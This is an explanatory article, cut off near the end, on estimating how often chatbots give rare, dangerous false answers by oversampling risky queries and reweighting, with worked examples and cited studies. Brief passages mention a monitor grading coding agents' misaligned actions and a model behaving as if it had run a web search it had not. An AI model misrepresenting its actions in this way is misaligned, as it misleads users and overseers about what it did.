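# Estimating how often AI systems make rare, serious false statements by oversampling risky queries

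## Why a random sample misses rare, serious falsehoods

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers. Most of these do little harm, but a few could injure someone who acted on them. In a capable model, these serious falsehoods may turn up only once in thousands of answers. Developers, regulators and outside auditors want to know how often they occur. The usual method is to check a random sample and count them, but for events this rare, the sample needed is too expensive to check. An auditor can instead oversample, which means checking more of the queries that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the count for the oversampling. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling, and engineers use it to estimate how often safety-critical systems fail.

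### The quantity the auditor wants

The target population is the stream of queries whose falsehood rate the auditor wants to know, such as every message that adults send to a consumer chatbot in one month. Each query x makes up some share p(x) of that stream. The choice of stream affects the measured rate. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI bases its statistics on ChatGPT use on a monthly sample of 1 million messages from account holders who declare an age of 18 or over, excluding enterprise customers and its coding product. In September 2026, 20.2% of the messages sought information, 28.1% sought practical guidance and 21.4% concerned writing. A request to polish a cover letter offers little room for a dangerous falsehood, so an auditor who includes such requests will report a lower rate than one who looks only at medical questions put to the same model. Both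 rates can be correct for their own streams.

Falsehoods also differ greatly in how much harm they can do. If a model says Ada Lovelace was born in 1816 instead of 1815, a pupil may lose a mark. If it tells a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to take methotrexate every day, the patient could die, because doctors prescribe the drug only once a week for that condition and daily doses can kill. An ordinary accuracy test counts each of these as one error.

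From here on, a severe falsehood means a false statement that a grader places above a stated threshold of possible harm. The grader considers what could happen to someone who believed the answer, since the auditor can seldom trace what did happen. Sometimes a case does surface. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* mentions a Florida pastor who sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The auditor should write down the threshold before grading starts, or the rate will shift with the graders' sense of what counts as serious.

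The verdict on a single answer is its label: 1 if the answer contains a severe falsehood, 0 if it does not. A person or another model can supply it. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a sound answer on Monday and a dangerous one on Tuesday. Each query x therefore has a failure probability r(x), the chance that one answer to it contains a severe falsehood. The severe-falsehood rate, written μ, averages those chances over the target population:

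μ = Σ p(x) r(x)

with the sum running over all queries. It is the share of answers, in real use, that contain a severe falsehood. An answer with three of them counts once.

### An example population

Invented numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow, and the same ones will serve throughout. An auditor has a risk score, meaning a cheap prediction, made before any labelling, of how likely a query is to produce a severe falsehood. The score marks 2% of queries as risky (questions about drug doses, say). These form the flagged group, and all the others form the unflagged group. Severe falsehoods occur in 0.5% of answers to flagged queries and in 1 of every 100,000 answers to unflagged ones. The overall rate is then

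μ = 0.02 × 0.005 + 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0001098,

or 1.098 per 10,000 answers. The auditor knows none of these rates and can afford 10,000 labels.

| | Flagged group | Unflagged group | Target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Severe-falsehood rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.098 in 10,000 |
| Share of all severe falsehoods | 91% | 9% | 100% |
| Labels in a random sample of 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
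| Severe falsehoods expected in that sample | 1.0 | 0.098 | 1.098 |

### What 10,000 random labels reveal

With a random sample, the estimate of μ is the number of severe falsehoods found divided by n, the number of labels. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many repeated audits, is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). For a rare event, 1 − μ is close to 1, so the standard error is approximately √(μ/n). In the example, this is about 1.05 per 10,000, almost as large as the rate itself, 1.098 per 10,000.

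In 33% of these audits, the auditor finds no severe falsehoods. In 37% the auditor finds exactly one, in 20% two, and in the remaining 10% three or more, which would put the reported rate at nearly three times the true rate or higher. The reported rates average out to the true rate over many audits, but the auditor runs only one. A clean result also does little to distinguish good models from bad ones. A model with half the example's rate would have a clean result 58% of the time, and a model with twice the rate would have one 11% of the time.

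The relative standard error is the standard error divided by μ, or 1/√(nμ). Since nμ is the number of severe falsehoods the auditor can expect to find, the audit's precision depends only on that number. To reduce the relative standard error to 10%, the auditor needs to find about 100 severe falsehoods, which takes 100/0.0001098, or about 911,000 labels, 91 times the budget.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for a model that fails once in 100,000 attempts and find that the same 10% precision would take 10 million runs. They judge that infeasible, even though their test problems are school mathematics with known answers, which a computer can mark.

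A random sample works well for measuring common errors. If 3% of answers contained a falsehood, 10,000 randomly sampled answers would include about 300 with one, and we could estimate the rate to within about 6% of its value. A sample of the same size can be nearly useless for estimating the rate of rare, serious falsehoods.

### What a clean sample allows the auditor to claim

An auditor who finds nothing has an awkward result to report. The estimate is zero, and putting zero into the formula for the standard error gives an error of zero too, which is absurd. A better approach is to work out which rates the clean sample makes implausible. If the true rate is π, the chance that n labels in a row all come back clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, a derivation that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from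 the bench* sets out for small clinical trials:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any rate above that value would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so that value is a 95% upper bound. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation known as the "rule of three".

Drug safety specialists have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. A typical example is *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller. The investigators planned for 1,250 patients, so that if none of them had a liver problem, they could say with 95% confidence that the true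 rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But the rule is useful only when the count is zero, and they expected about 16 such problems in a group of that kind anyway, so they added a comparison group.

In the example, an auditor who found no serious falsehoods in 10,000 labeled answers could correctly claim that the rate is below 3 per 10,000. But that bound is nearly three times the real rate, so anyone who reads it as an estimate will think the model is worse than it is. The drug safety review warns against the same mistake when nobody has observed a side effect.

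Showing that a model makes serious false statements in at most 1 in 100,000 answers takes 300,000 labeled answers with no such statement among them. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. A model with a rate ten times lower, at one in a million, would pass 74% of the time, so an auditor could label 300,000 answers from a very good model and still fail to establish the bound.

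A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the labellers checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection was in any trial that recorded no harm, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Thoroughness matters at least as much here. If labellers catch only half of the severe falsehoods, 10,000 clean labels give an upper bound of 6 per 10,000 instead of 3.

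### Why the auditor cannot simply buy more labels

Answers are easy to collect. OpenAI's monthly sample of a million messages is already larger than the 911,000 needed in the example. But an automated system sorts those messages by subject, which is far easier than deciding whether an answer contains a dangerous error. To judge a stated dose, the labeller may need a pharmacist's training and a current reference work, and may have to consider what the user said about age, kidneys or other medicines.

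Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 260 physicians gave OpenAI feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. At that pace, the same panel would need a year to produce 300,000 labels and about three years to produce 911,000. Checking every fact in an answer probably takes longer than giving feedback on it. If a proper check took ten minutes, which is a guess, 10,000 labels would take one person most of a working year, and 911,000 would take about 84 working years. Few models stay in service long enough for an audit of that size to be worth finishing. Models can label faster than people, but they also make errors.

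A rate of severe falsehoods that would cost too much to measure can still matter, because so many people use AI systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites an OpenAI figure of more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health, up from the figure of over 230 million in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* in January. If each of those 300 million people asked one question a week, a model with the example's overall rate would give about 33,000 of them a severe falsehood. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would still give one to 3,000 people. Both rates are invented, and the true ones could be higher or lower.

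Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. Even at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once a day. They add that evaluations with few samples can give a false sense of security. Kim and colleagues make a related point about comparing models. Over a million queries, a model that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times and one that is 99.999% reliable fails 10 times, yet a test of a few hundred questions would usually give both a perfect score.

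### Looking where the falsehoods are

One shortcut is to test the model only on hard cases. EMARKETER describes a study of 60 clinical scenarios in which ChatGPT missed about 52% of the cases that physicians classed as emergencies. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often the 300 million weekly askers get a dangerous answer, because researchers chose the scenarios and nobody knows what share of real queries resembles them.

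Oversampling risky queries finds more severe falsehoods, and reweighting the results makes the estimate reflect real use. In the example, a random sample uses 9,800 of its 10,000 labels on unflagged queries, where the auditor can expect to find 0.1 severe falsehoods. If the auditor instead used 5,000 of the labels on flagged queries, those labels would find 25 severe falsehoods on average. Flagged queries would then make up half the sample but only 2% of real use, so the raw rate would be too high. To correct this, the auditor multiplies each result by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the sample. The other 5,000 labels still go to unflagged queries, because about one in eleven severe falsehoods in real use occurs there. If the auditor left that group out, the estimate would omit those cases and nothing in the data would show that they were missing.

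## How weighting turns an oversampled set into a population rate

The two-group correction also works for individual queries, as long as the auditor knows how much the design raised or lowered each query's chance of being sampled.

### The estimator and why it is right on average

The auditor draws queries from a proposal distribution, where q(x) is the chance that any one draw picks query x. Each query then has an importance weight:

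w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A query that turns up ten times as often in the sample as in real use has a weight of 0.1, and one that turns up half as often has a weight of 2. The auditor draws n queries, labels the model's answer to each and averages the labels, written y, after multiplying each by its weight:

estimate of μ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

If the auditor samples at random from real use, q equals p, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the number of serious false statements found divided by n.

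To see why the estimate is right on average, take a single draw. The auditor picks query x with probability q(x), and the label for that query averages r(x), its failure probability. The weighted label therefore averages

E[w y] = Σ q(x) × (p(x) / q(x)) × r(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) = μ.

The q(x) cancels. Averaging n such draws does not change the expected value, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that the estimates from many repeated audits would average out to the true rate.

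The proof does not depend on the quality of the risk score, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Pinterest relies on this every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Its moderation models score each item for risk, and the sampling favours items with high scores, but the scores play no part in deciding whether an item breaks the rules. When engineers replace the scoring model, they run the old and new versions side by side and check that the two estimates agree within statistical error. A chatbot auditor with two risk scores could run the same check.

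Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also tested the method on three very small language models. They estimated how often a random input would make each model produce a particular token, or word fragment. To have a right answer to compare against, they picked tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had established by running more than 4 billion random inputs. Each method then had 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find such an event reliably. Both versions of importance sampling came closer to the truth than random sampling and two methods that extrapolated from the models' internal numbers. The researchers' task was easier than an auditor's would be, because they had written the input distribution themselves and so knew p(x) exactly, and because a computer could check for the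 token.

### The condition the proof depends on

The cancellation fails if q(x) is zero. A query with no chance of selection never enters the sample, so its p(x) r(x) is missing from the average. The estimate is therefore too low on average unless q(x) is above zero for every query that can produce a severe falsehood in real use. The auditor could safely skip queries that never produce one, but nobody knows which queries those are, so the auditor should give every query in the target population some chance of selection.

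Pinterest's formula bases an item's chance of selection on its number of views and its risk score, with a small positive constant added to the score so that an item scoring zero can still enter the sample. The engineers give new items without a score a typical one, such as the day's median. Wu and Hilton's method also keeps the chance of selection positive, by multiplying p(x) by a factor that is always positive. If some falsehoods have only a tiny chance of selection, the estimator remains unbiased in theory, but nearly every audit will miss them.

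### The example with 5,000 labels in each group

Suppose the auditor splits the 10,000 labels evenly between the two groups, and the labellers find the expected 25 severe falsehoods in answers to the flagged queries and none in answers to the others.

| | Flagged group | Unflagged group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 2% | 98% |
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 0.04 | 1.96 |
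| Severe falsehoods found in 5,000 labels | 25 | 0 |
| Found, multiplied by weight | 1.0 | 0 |

The raw rate in the sample is 25 answers in 10,000, or 0.25%. The weighted rate is 25 × 0.04 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). The true rate is 1.098 in 10,000, so the raw rate is about 23 times the true rate, while the weighted rate is 9% too low.

The missing 9% comes from the unflagged group. A single severe falsehood found there would add 1.96 / 10,000, nearly tripling the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 2.96 in 10,000. One unflagged finding counts as much as 49 flagged ones. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 in the unflagged group and 5,000 labels there, about 95% of audits find nothing in that group, and their estimates centre on 1 in 10,000. The other 5% find at least one severe falsehood there, and their estimates are about 3 in 10,000 or more. Averaged over all audits, the weighted count is 25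 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 1.96 = 1.098 per 10,000 labels, which is the true rate.

Being unbiased therefore guarantees only that the estimates are right on average over many audits, most of which come out a little low and a few much too high. An auditor who finds a severe falsehood in the unflagged group can't discard it as a fluke, because the occasional high estimates bring the average up to the true rate. It is sensible to have a second expert check that label, since it accounts for two-thirds of the estimate.

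The variance of the estimate depends on the sampling probabilities. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance".

### Sampling from a log of real queries

The auditor can calculate the weight without knowing p(x), even though p(x) appears in the formula. This matters because nobody can say what share of all chatbot messages consists of the exact words "can I take two of these with wine?" If the auditor picks flagged queries at random from a log of real use, the chance of picking x is q(x) = 0.5 × p(x) / 0.02. Dividing p(x) by this gives a weight of 0.04, whatever the value of p(x). The auditor only needs to know how much the design oversampled the query.

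Survey statisticians developed this kind of sampling long before chatbots, because they often had good reason to sample some farms or households more often than others. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which Dobi and colleagues credit to a 1943 paper by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, applies to sampling with replacement, where the same item can be drawn more than once. It estimates a total by dividing each sampled item's value by its chance of selection on each draw, then averaging the results. If each item's value is p(x) times its label, this is the importance-sampling estimator.

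At Pinterest, the value is the label multiplied by the number of views, since a prohibited image that a million people saw matters more than one that ten people saw. A chatbot auditor who removes duplicate queries from a log similarly has to account for how often each query was sent. If the auditor draws evenly from the list of distinct queries, a query sent 300 times needs 300 times the weight of one sent once. Otherwise the audit measures the share of distinct queries that went wrong instead of the share of answers that did.

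Drawing with replacement can waste labels. If an auditor makes 5,000 draws with replacement from 20,000 flagged messages, about 580 of the draws will be repeats. A repeat gives no new information if the auditor is grading answers already in the log, but it is useful if the model writes a new answer each time, because the new answer might be wrong where the old one was right.

An auditor grading logged answers will therefore prefer to sample without replacement, which is the case that Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, addressed. Their estimator uses the inclusion probability, the chance that a message ends up anywhere in the sample. Write h(x) for it. As the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* sets out, the estimated total is

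Σ y(x) / h(x), summed over the sampled messages,

and 1/h(x) is the message's design weight, the number of messages in the log that it stands for. The proof is the same cancellation as before: a message contributes y/h with probability h, which averages to y. For the same reason, h(x) must be above zero wherever a severe falsehood can occur.

The auditor samples 5,000 of the 20,000 flagged messages in the million-message log, so each flagged message has an inclusion probability of 0.25 and each sampled one stands for 4. Each of the 980,000 unflagged messages has an inclusion probability of about 0.005, and each sampled one stands for 196. The 25 severe falsehoods found, all in flagged messages, therefore represent 100 in the log, or 1 in 10,000 again. These counts may be easier to explain to a regulator than an importance weight of 0.04.

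Inclusion probabilities are simple to calculate for two groups but harder when every message has its own risk score. Pinterest's system handles the harder case by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item as it streams past, computing −log(U) divided by the item's sampling weight, and keeping the m items with the smallest results. Items with large sampling weights tend to get small results, so the system keeps more of them. If τ is the largest result kept, an item with sampling weight v had an inclusion probability of roughly 1 − exp(−vτ). The system never has to store the whole stream, which is billions of views a day. Dobi and colleagues find that sampling with and without replacement gives similar estimates for large populations, with slightly less variation without replacement.

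### When the auditor knows the weights only up to a constant

Sometimes the auditor knows that the design favoured flagged queries 49 times as much as unflagged ones, but not what share of real use either group makes up. The ratio estimator, which simulation specialists call self-normalised importance sampling, copes with this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimate of μ = Σ w y / Σ w

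Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the estimated rate, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. The auditor can therefore use weights of 1 and 49 in place of 0.04 and 1.96. In the example, the rate is then 25 / (5,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 49) = 25 / 250,000, or 1 in 10,000 as before.

The ratio form also suits subgroups. Suppose the auditor wants the rate among Spanish-language messages but doesn't know how many the full log contains. The sample has 300 flagged and 100 unflagged messages in Spanish, with two severe falsehoods, both in flagged messages. The estimate is (2 × 0.04) / (300 × 0.04 + 100 × 1.96), or about 3.8 in 10,000. An estimate based on two falsehoods is very uncertain, but the same calculation works for any subgroup without a new sample. Pinterest uses this method to break down its daily figure by country or by the age of the content.

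This convenience makes the estimate slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. The bias is inversely proportional to the sample size. If the auditor draws 10,000 queries at random from the half-and-half proposal in the example, the bias is about 0.02% of the rate, which is too small to matter.

The ratio form also has the stricter condition that q(x) must be above zero for every query that occurs in real use, including harmless ones, because the sum of the weights stands in for the whole target population. If an auditor samples only flagged queries, the ordinary weighted estimator gives 1 in 10,000 on average, which is close to the true rate even though it misses falsehoods on unflagged queries. In the ratio form, the weights are all equal and cancel, leaving the flagged group's rate of 0.5%, about 46 times too high.

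### Estimating harm instead of a rate

A rate counts every falsehood above the threshold equally, whether the likely result is a visit to a doctor or a death. To capture the difference, an auditor can replace the yes/no label with a severity grade. The mean of w times the grade then estimates the average harm per answer. The proof still holds, with the average grade of the answers to x in place of r(x).

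Suppose the auditor assigns 1 point to a falsehood that could send the user to a doctor, 10 to one that could cause a hospital stay and 100 to one that could kill. Of the 25 flagged answers, graders put 20 in the lowest category, 4 in the middle and 1 in the highest. That makes 20 + 40 + 100 = 160 points, and the weighted estimate is 160 × 0.04 / 10,000, or 6.4 points per 10,000 answers. More than 60% of the total comes from one answer. If graders had given that answer 10 points instead of 100, the estimate would have been 2.8 points per 10,000.

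A severity-weighted estimate may rest on far fewer findings than the rate does, and it is reliable only if the points reflect how much worse one level is than another, not just their order. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, a monitoring model grades the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. These definitions don't imply that a level 4 event is one-third worse than a level 3 event, so an average of the grades would mean little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead counts events at level 3 or above, and reports about 53% fewer such flags for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

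An auditor of falsehoods can do the same by reporting a weighted rate for each grade, which in the example gives 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04 per 10,000 answers. Readers who disagree with the points can then apply their own.

### Why the error rate on a hard test set is not a population rate

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini gives wrong answers to 75% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 26% wrong and declines to answer 52%. A test's error rate is Σ q(x) r(x), where q is the mix of questions that the test's makers chose, so a different mix would produce a different figure. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of what o4-mini told its users was false. The unweighted 0.25% in the example also depends on the mix of questions chosen.

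Most hard test sets cannot be weighted afterwards to give a population rate. If an expert wrote the questions, nobody knows how often users ask them, so p(x) is unknown. If the makers picked the questions by judgement, nobody knows each question's chance of being included, so q(x) is unknown too. Ordinary queries that the makers never considered had no chance of being included, which breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate.

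Conversations that users have reported as wrong come from real use, but one enters the set only if an earlier model made an error and the user both noticed and reported it. The chance of that is unknown and varies greatly. It is probably lowest for the falsehoods that matter most. A patient who believes a wrong dose is in danger because they believe it, and for the same reason they are unlikely to report it. Similarly, across Pinterest's policies, the estimated share of views going to prohibited content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

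### What OpenAI reports on prompts that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 and repeated the user-reported errors significantly less often. OpenAI says these conversations are especially prone to error and don't represent all use.

*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the August update, reports results on three sets of difficult prompts: factual questions typical of ChatGPT use, conversations that users had flagged, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access checked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. A smaller model's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial set and about 30% lower on the other two. OpenAI warns that the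 underlying values "do not reflect production prevalence". It used flagged conversations again for GPT-6 Astra in September, and wrote that the error rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

OpenAI reports no weights or corrected rates in the hallucination sections of these three cards. The results show that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations of this kind, but not how many errors ChatGPT's users see. The cards also count factual errors in general, so even a corrected figure would not be the rate of severe falsehoods.

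Comparing two models on a hard set can mislead, as an absolute rate from that set can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested such comparisons at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using categories of prohibited content. In 13 cases where the rate in real use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, difficult prompts had predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about what chance would give. The researchers' own method, which takes a uniform sample of real conversations and has the new model write the next reply, got 12 of the 13 right. The sample is small, the researchers were testing their own method, and whether factual errors behave like prohibited content is an open question.

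OpenAI already publishes population rates for other kinds of failure. In the GPT-5.6 card, it used the uniform-sample method to forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment rules. It also applied the method to fabricated facts, the category closest to serious false statements. OpenAI calls the overall rate of fabricated facts very low but cautions that the model grading them is less precise for this category. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. AIGazine, a news site, reports that 5.8% of the answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking contained at least one major error. That figure is secondhand, and a major error need not be dangerous.

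Estimates from uniform samples can also be wrong. In one category, where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2. They attributed most of the gap to differences between the test environment and the live product. Weighting would not have helped, because it corrects the mix of queries but not differences between the test answers and the ones users get.

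They also miss rare failures, as any random sample does. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could skew the sample towards likely failures and then correct for the skew.

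## Which queries to oversample

The weights remove any bias that a poor risk score would introduce into the estimate, so the score only has to be good enough to reduce the number of labels needed. An auditor can build the score from features of the query, models trained on past errors and users' complaints. Each signal's usefulness depends on how many times higher the error rate is when the signal is present, so a feature that raises the rate from 1% to 10% is more useful than one that raises it from 40% to 60%.

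### Obscure subjects

A model learns a fact poorly if its training text mentions that fact only once or twice. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a version of this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For such facts, a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies must produce falsehoods at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea on very simple models trained on film data, controlling how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%.

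The pattern also shows up in large models. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5, a 2025 model, write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models without searching the web. A smaller model split each answer into about 27 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers ranked the subjects by page views and divided them into three tiers with equal total views. The top tier included only 81 rivers.

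| Share of GPT-5's claims that the checker could not support | Most-viewed subjects | Least-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers, using the subject's own page | 26% | 50% |
| Rivers, using related pages as well | 34% | 47% |
| Disasters, using the subject's own page | 12% | 37% |
| Disasters, using related pages as well | 24% | 38% |
| Cars, using the subject's own page | 23% | 37% |
| Cars, using related pages as well | 33% | 41% |

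An unsupported claim may still be true, because the page on a little-known river may be only a few paragraphs long. When the checker could also use related pages, the gap between famous and obscure subjects shrank by nearly half, so thin reference material may explain part of it. The extra pages also made GPT-5 look worse on famous subjects, perhaps because irrelevant passages misled the checker. River lengths are a cleaner test because the researchers could check GPT-5's answers against a database. Its typical error was 51 km for the most-viewed rivers and 99 km for the least-viewed, even though the famous rivers are generally longer.

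However, in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), which asked models to list what they knew about a subject, GPT-5.4's claims were less precise for better-known subjects. The checker used a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents per subject, which may cover only a small part of what people have written about a famous one. The method could therefore undercount true claims about famous subjects, just as checking against a short Wikipedia page undercounts true claims about obscure ones.

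*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, avoided the problem by using facts with a single known answer. It compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages sampled. Given the original passage with the fact missing, Gemini 3 Pro could supply it for 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, so it had stored nearly all of them. The study then tested recall with ordinary questions. The test was strict, counting a fact as recalled only if the model usually answered four different questions about it correctly. The model failed to recall 15% of the popular facts it had stored and 37% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering cut these failures to 4% and 17%. Reasoning narrowed the gap in percentage points but raised the ratio of the rare failure rate to the popular one from about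 2.4 to 4, so obscurity was a better signal for oversampling when the model reasoned.

Search helps but may not remove the gap between popular and obscure subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images by searching an encyclopedia. The system got 26% of questions wrong when the subject had over 10,000 page views a month, and 59% wrong when it had under 100. In a sample of 1,200 failures, 26% concerned subjects missing from the collection it searched. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that search components do worse on uncommon names. A current chatbot that can search the whole web may have a smaller gap than these systems.

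The auditor can score a query's obscurity by identifying its subject and looking up the subject's Wikipedia page views. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a set of test questions, combines page views with article length, links and the number of database entries. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), page views were a better predictor of what models knew than the number of Wikipedia languages covering a subject. The auditor should use page views in the language of the query where possible, because Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between English and Chinese page views for disasters. The auditor also needs to check that the name is matched to the right subject, since English Wikipedia covers eight rivers named Colorado River.

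### Numbers, dates and citations

A model that partly remembers a museum may still describe the building correctly, but a partly remembered founding year is wrong. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models answered questions about founding years wrongly 37–47% of the time, compared with under 1% for questions about capital cities. The paper attributes this to models giving any plausible four-digit number when they don't decline to answer. Part of the difference arises because capitals are famous and most museums are not. But the gap between recalling a subject's name and recalling its date widened for better-known subjects, so dates seem to be harder in themselves. Questions about doses could have the same problem, since 5 mg and 50 mg both look plausible, though founding years are weak evidence about doses.

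Citations also have a fixed form that is easy to fill with invented details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study that checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented citations paired a real author's name with a made-up title. Newer models also invent references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models that found rates from 14% to 95%, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds that models invent references even when they can search the web. These rates have no natural baseline, because an answer without citations can't contain a false one. Most invented references are harmless, but one attached to a wrong dose could persuade a nurse to trust the dose.

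### False premises

A user who asks "How much ibuprofen should I take with my warfarin?" assumes that the two are safe together, but the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. If a model answers with a dose, its answer implies that the assumption is correct.

How often models go along with false premises varies widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that had false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model invented an answer 69% of the time, versus about 26% and 13% for comparable Gemma and Llama models. The rates were lower in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested five models with prompts of many lengths. Direct agreement with a false premise did not exceed 8.3% in any condition and was mostly 3% or less.

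The wording may explain some of the difference. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model, Minerva, on the same falsehoods in different wordings. The model tended to go along with a falsehood when the question took it for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It corrected the falsehood when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth. So an auditor should look for questions that assume something false more than for users who state a wrong belief and ask whether it is right. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and the ratio for a frontier model could be much lower, so the auditor should measure it on the model under audit before using many labels on this feature.

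### Long answers

An answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 models, even without web access, can reach an error rate of about 1% per claim on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. At that rate, if errors were independent, an answer with one claim would contain an error 1% of the time, and an answer with 27 claims would contain at least one 24% of the time. In practice errors cluster, so the second figure is probably lower, but longer answers should still be much more likely to contain an error.

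Fan and colleagues also built a harder test, with conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. A claim failed if its cited source didn't exist or didn't support it, so some failed claims may have been true. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed without web search and about 30% with it. Errors became more common in later turns of a conversation, as models built on earlier mistakes, so the auditor can easily add the turn number to the risk score.

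An answer's length isn't known until the model writes it, but writing an answer costs far less than labelling one. The auditor can therefore have the model answer first, count the claims and include the count in the score. The labeller must then judge that same answer, not a new one, because the sampling probability was based on it.

### Models that predict errors

Instead of choosing features by hand, an auditor can train a classifier on past queries that a system answered wrongly. *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2024) describes an early example, HalluciBot, built at J.P. Morgan. The researchers reworded each of 369,837 questions five times, had GPT-3.5 answer all six versions, and trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether any of the six answers would be wrong. It was right on 69.5% of the test questions, compared with 59% for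 always predicting an error.

The data behind HalluciBot are more encouraging than the classifier. GPT-3.5 got all six versions right for about 45% of the questions and all six wrong for about 20%, so its errors depended heavily on the question. Newer models will get different questions wrong, so the auditor would have to train a new classifier for the current model.

A developer can also estimate a query's risk with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes on the activations that a model computes from a question before it starts to answer. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and used the share that were wrong as the target, which estimates the probability of an error of any kind.

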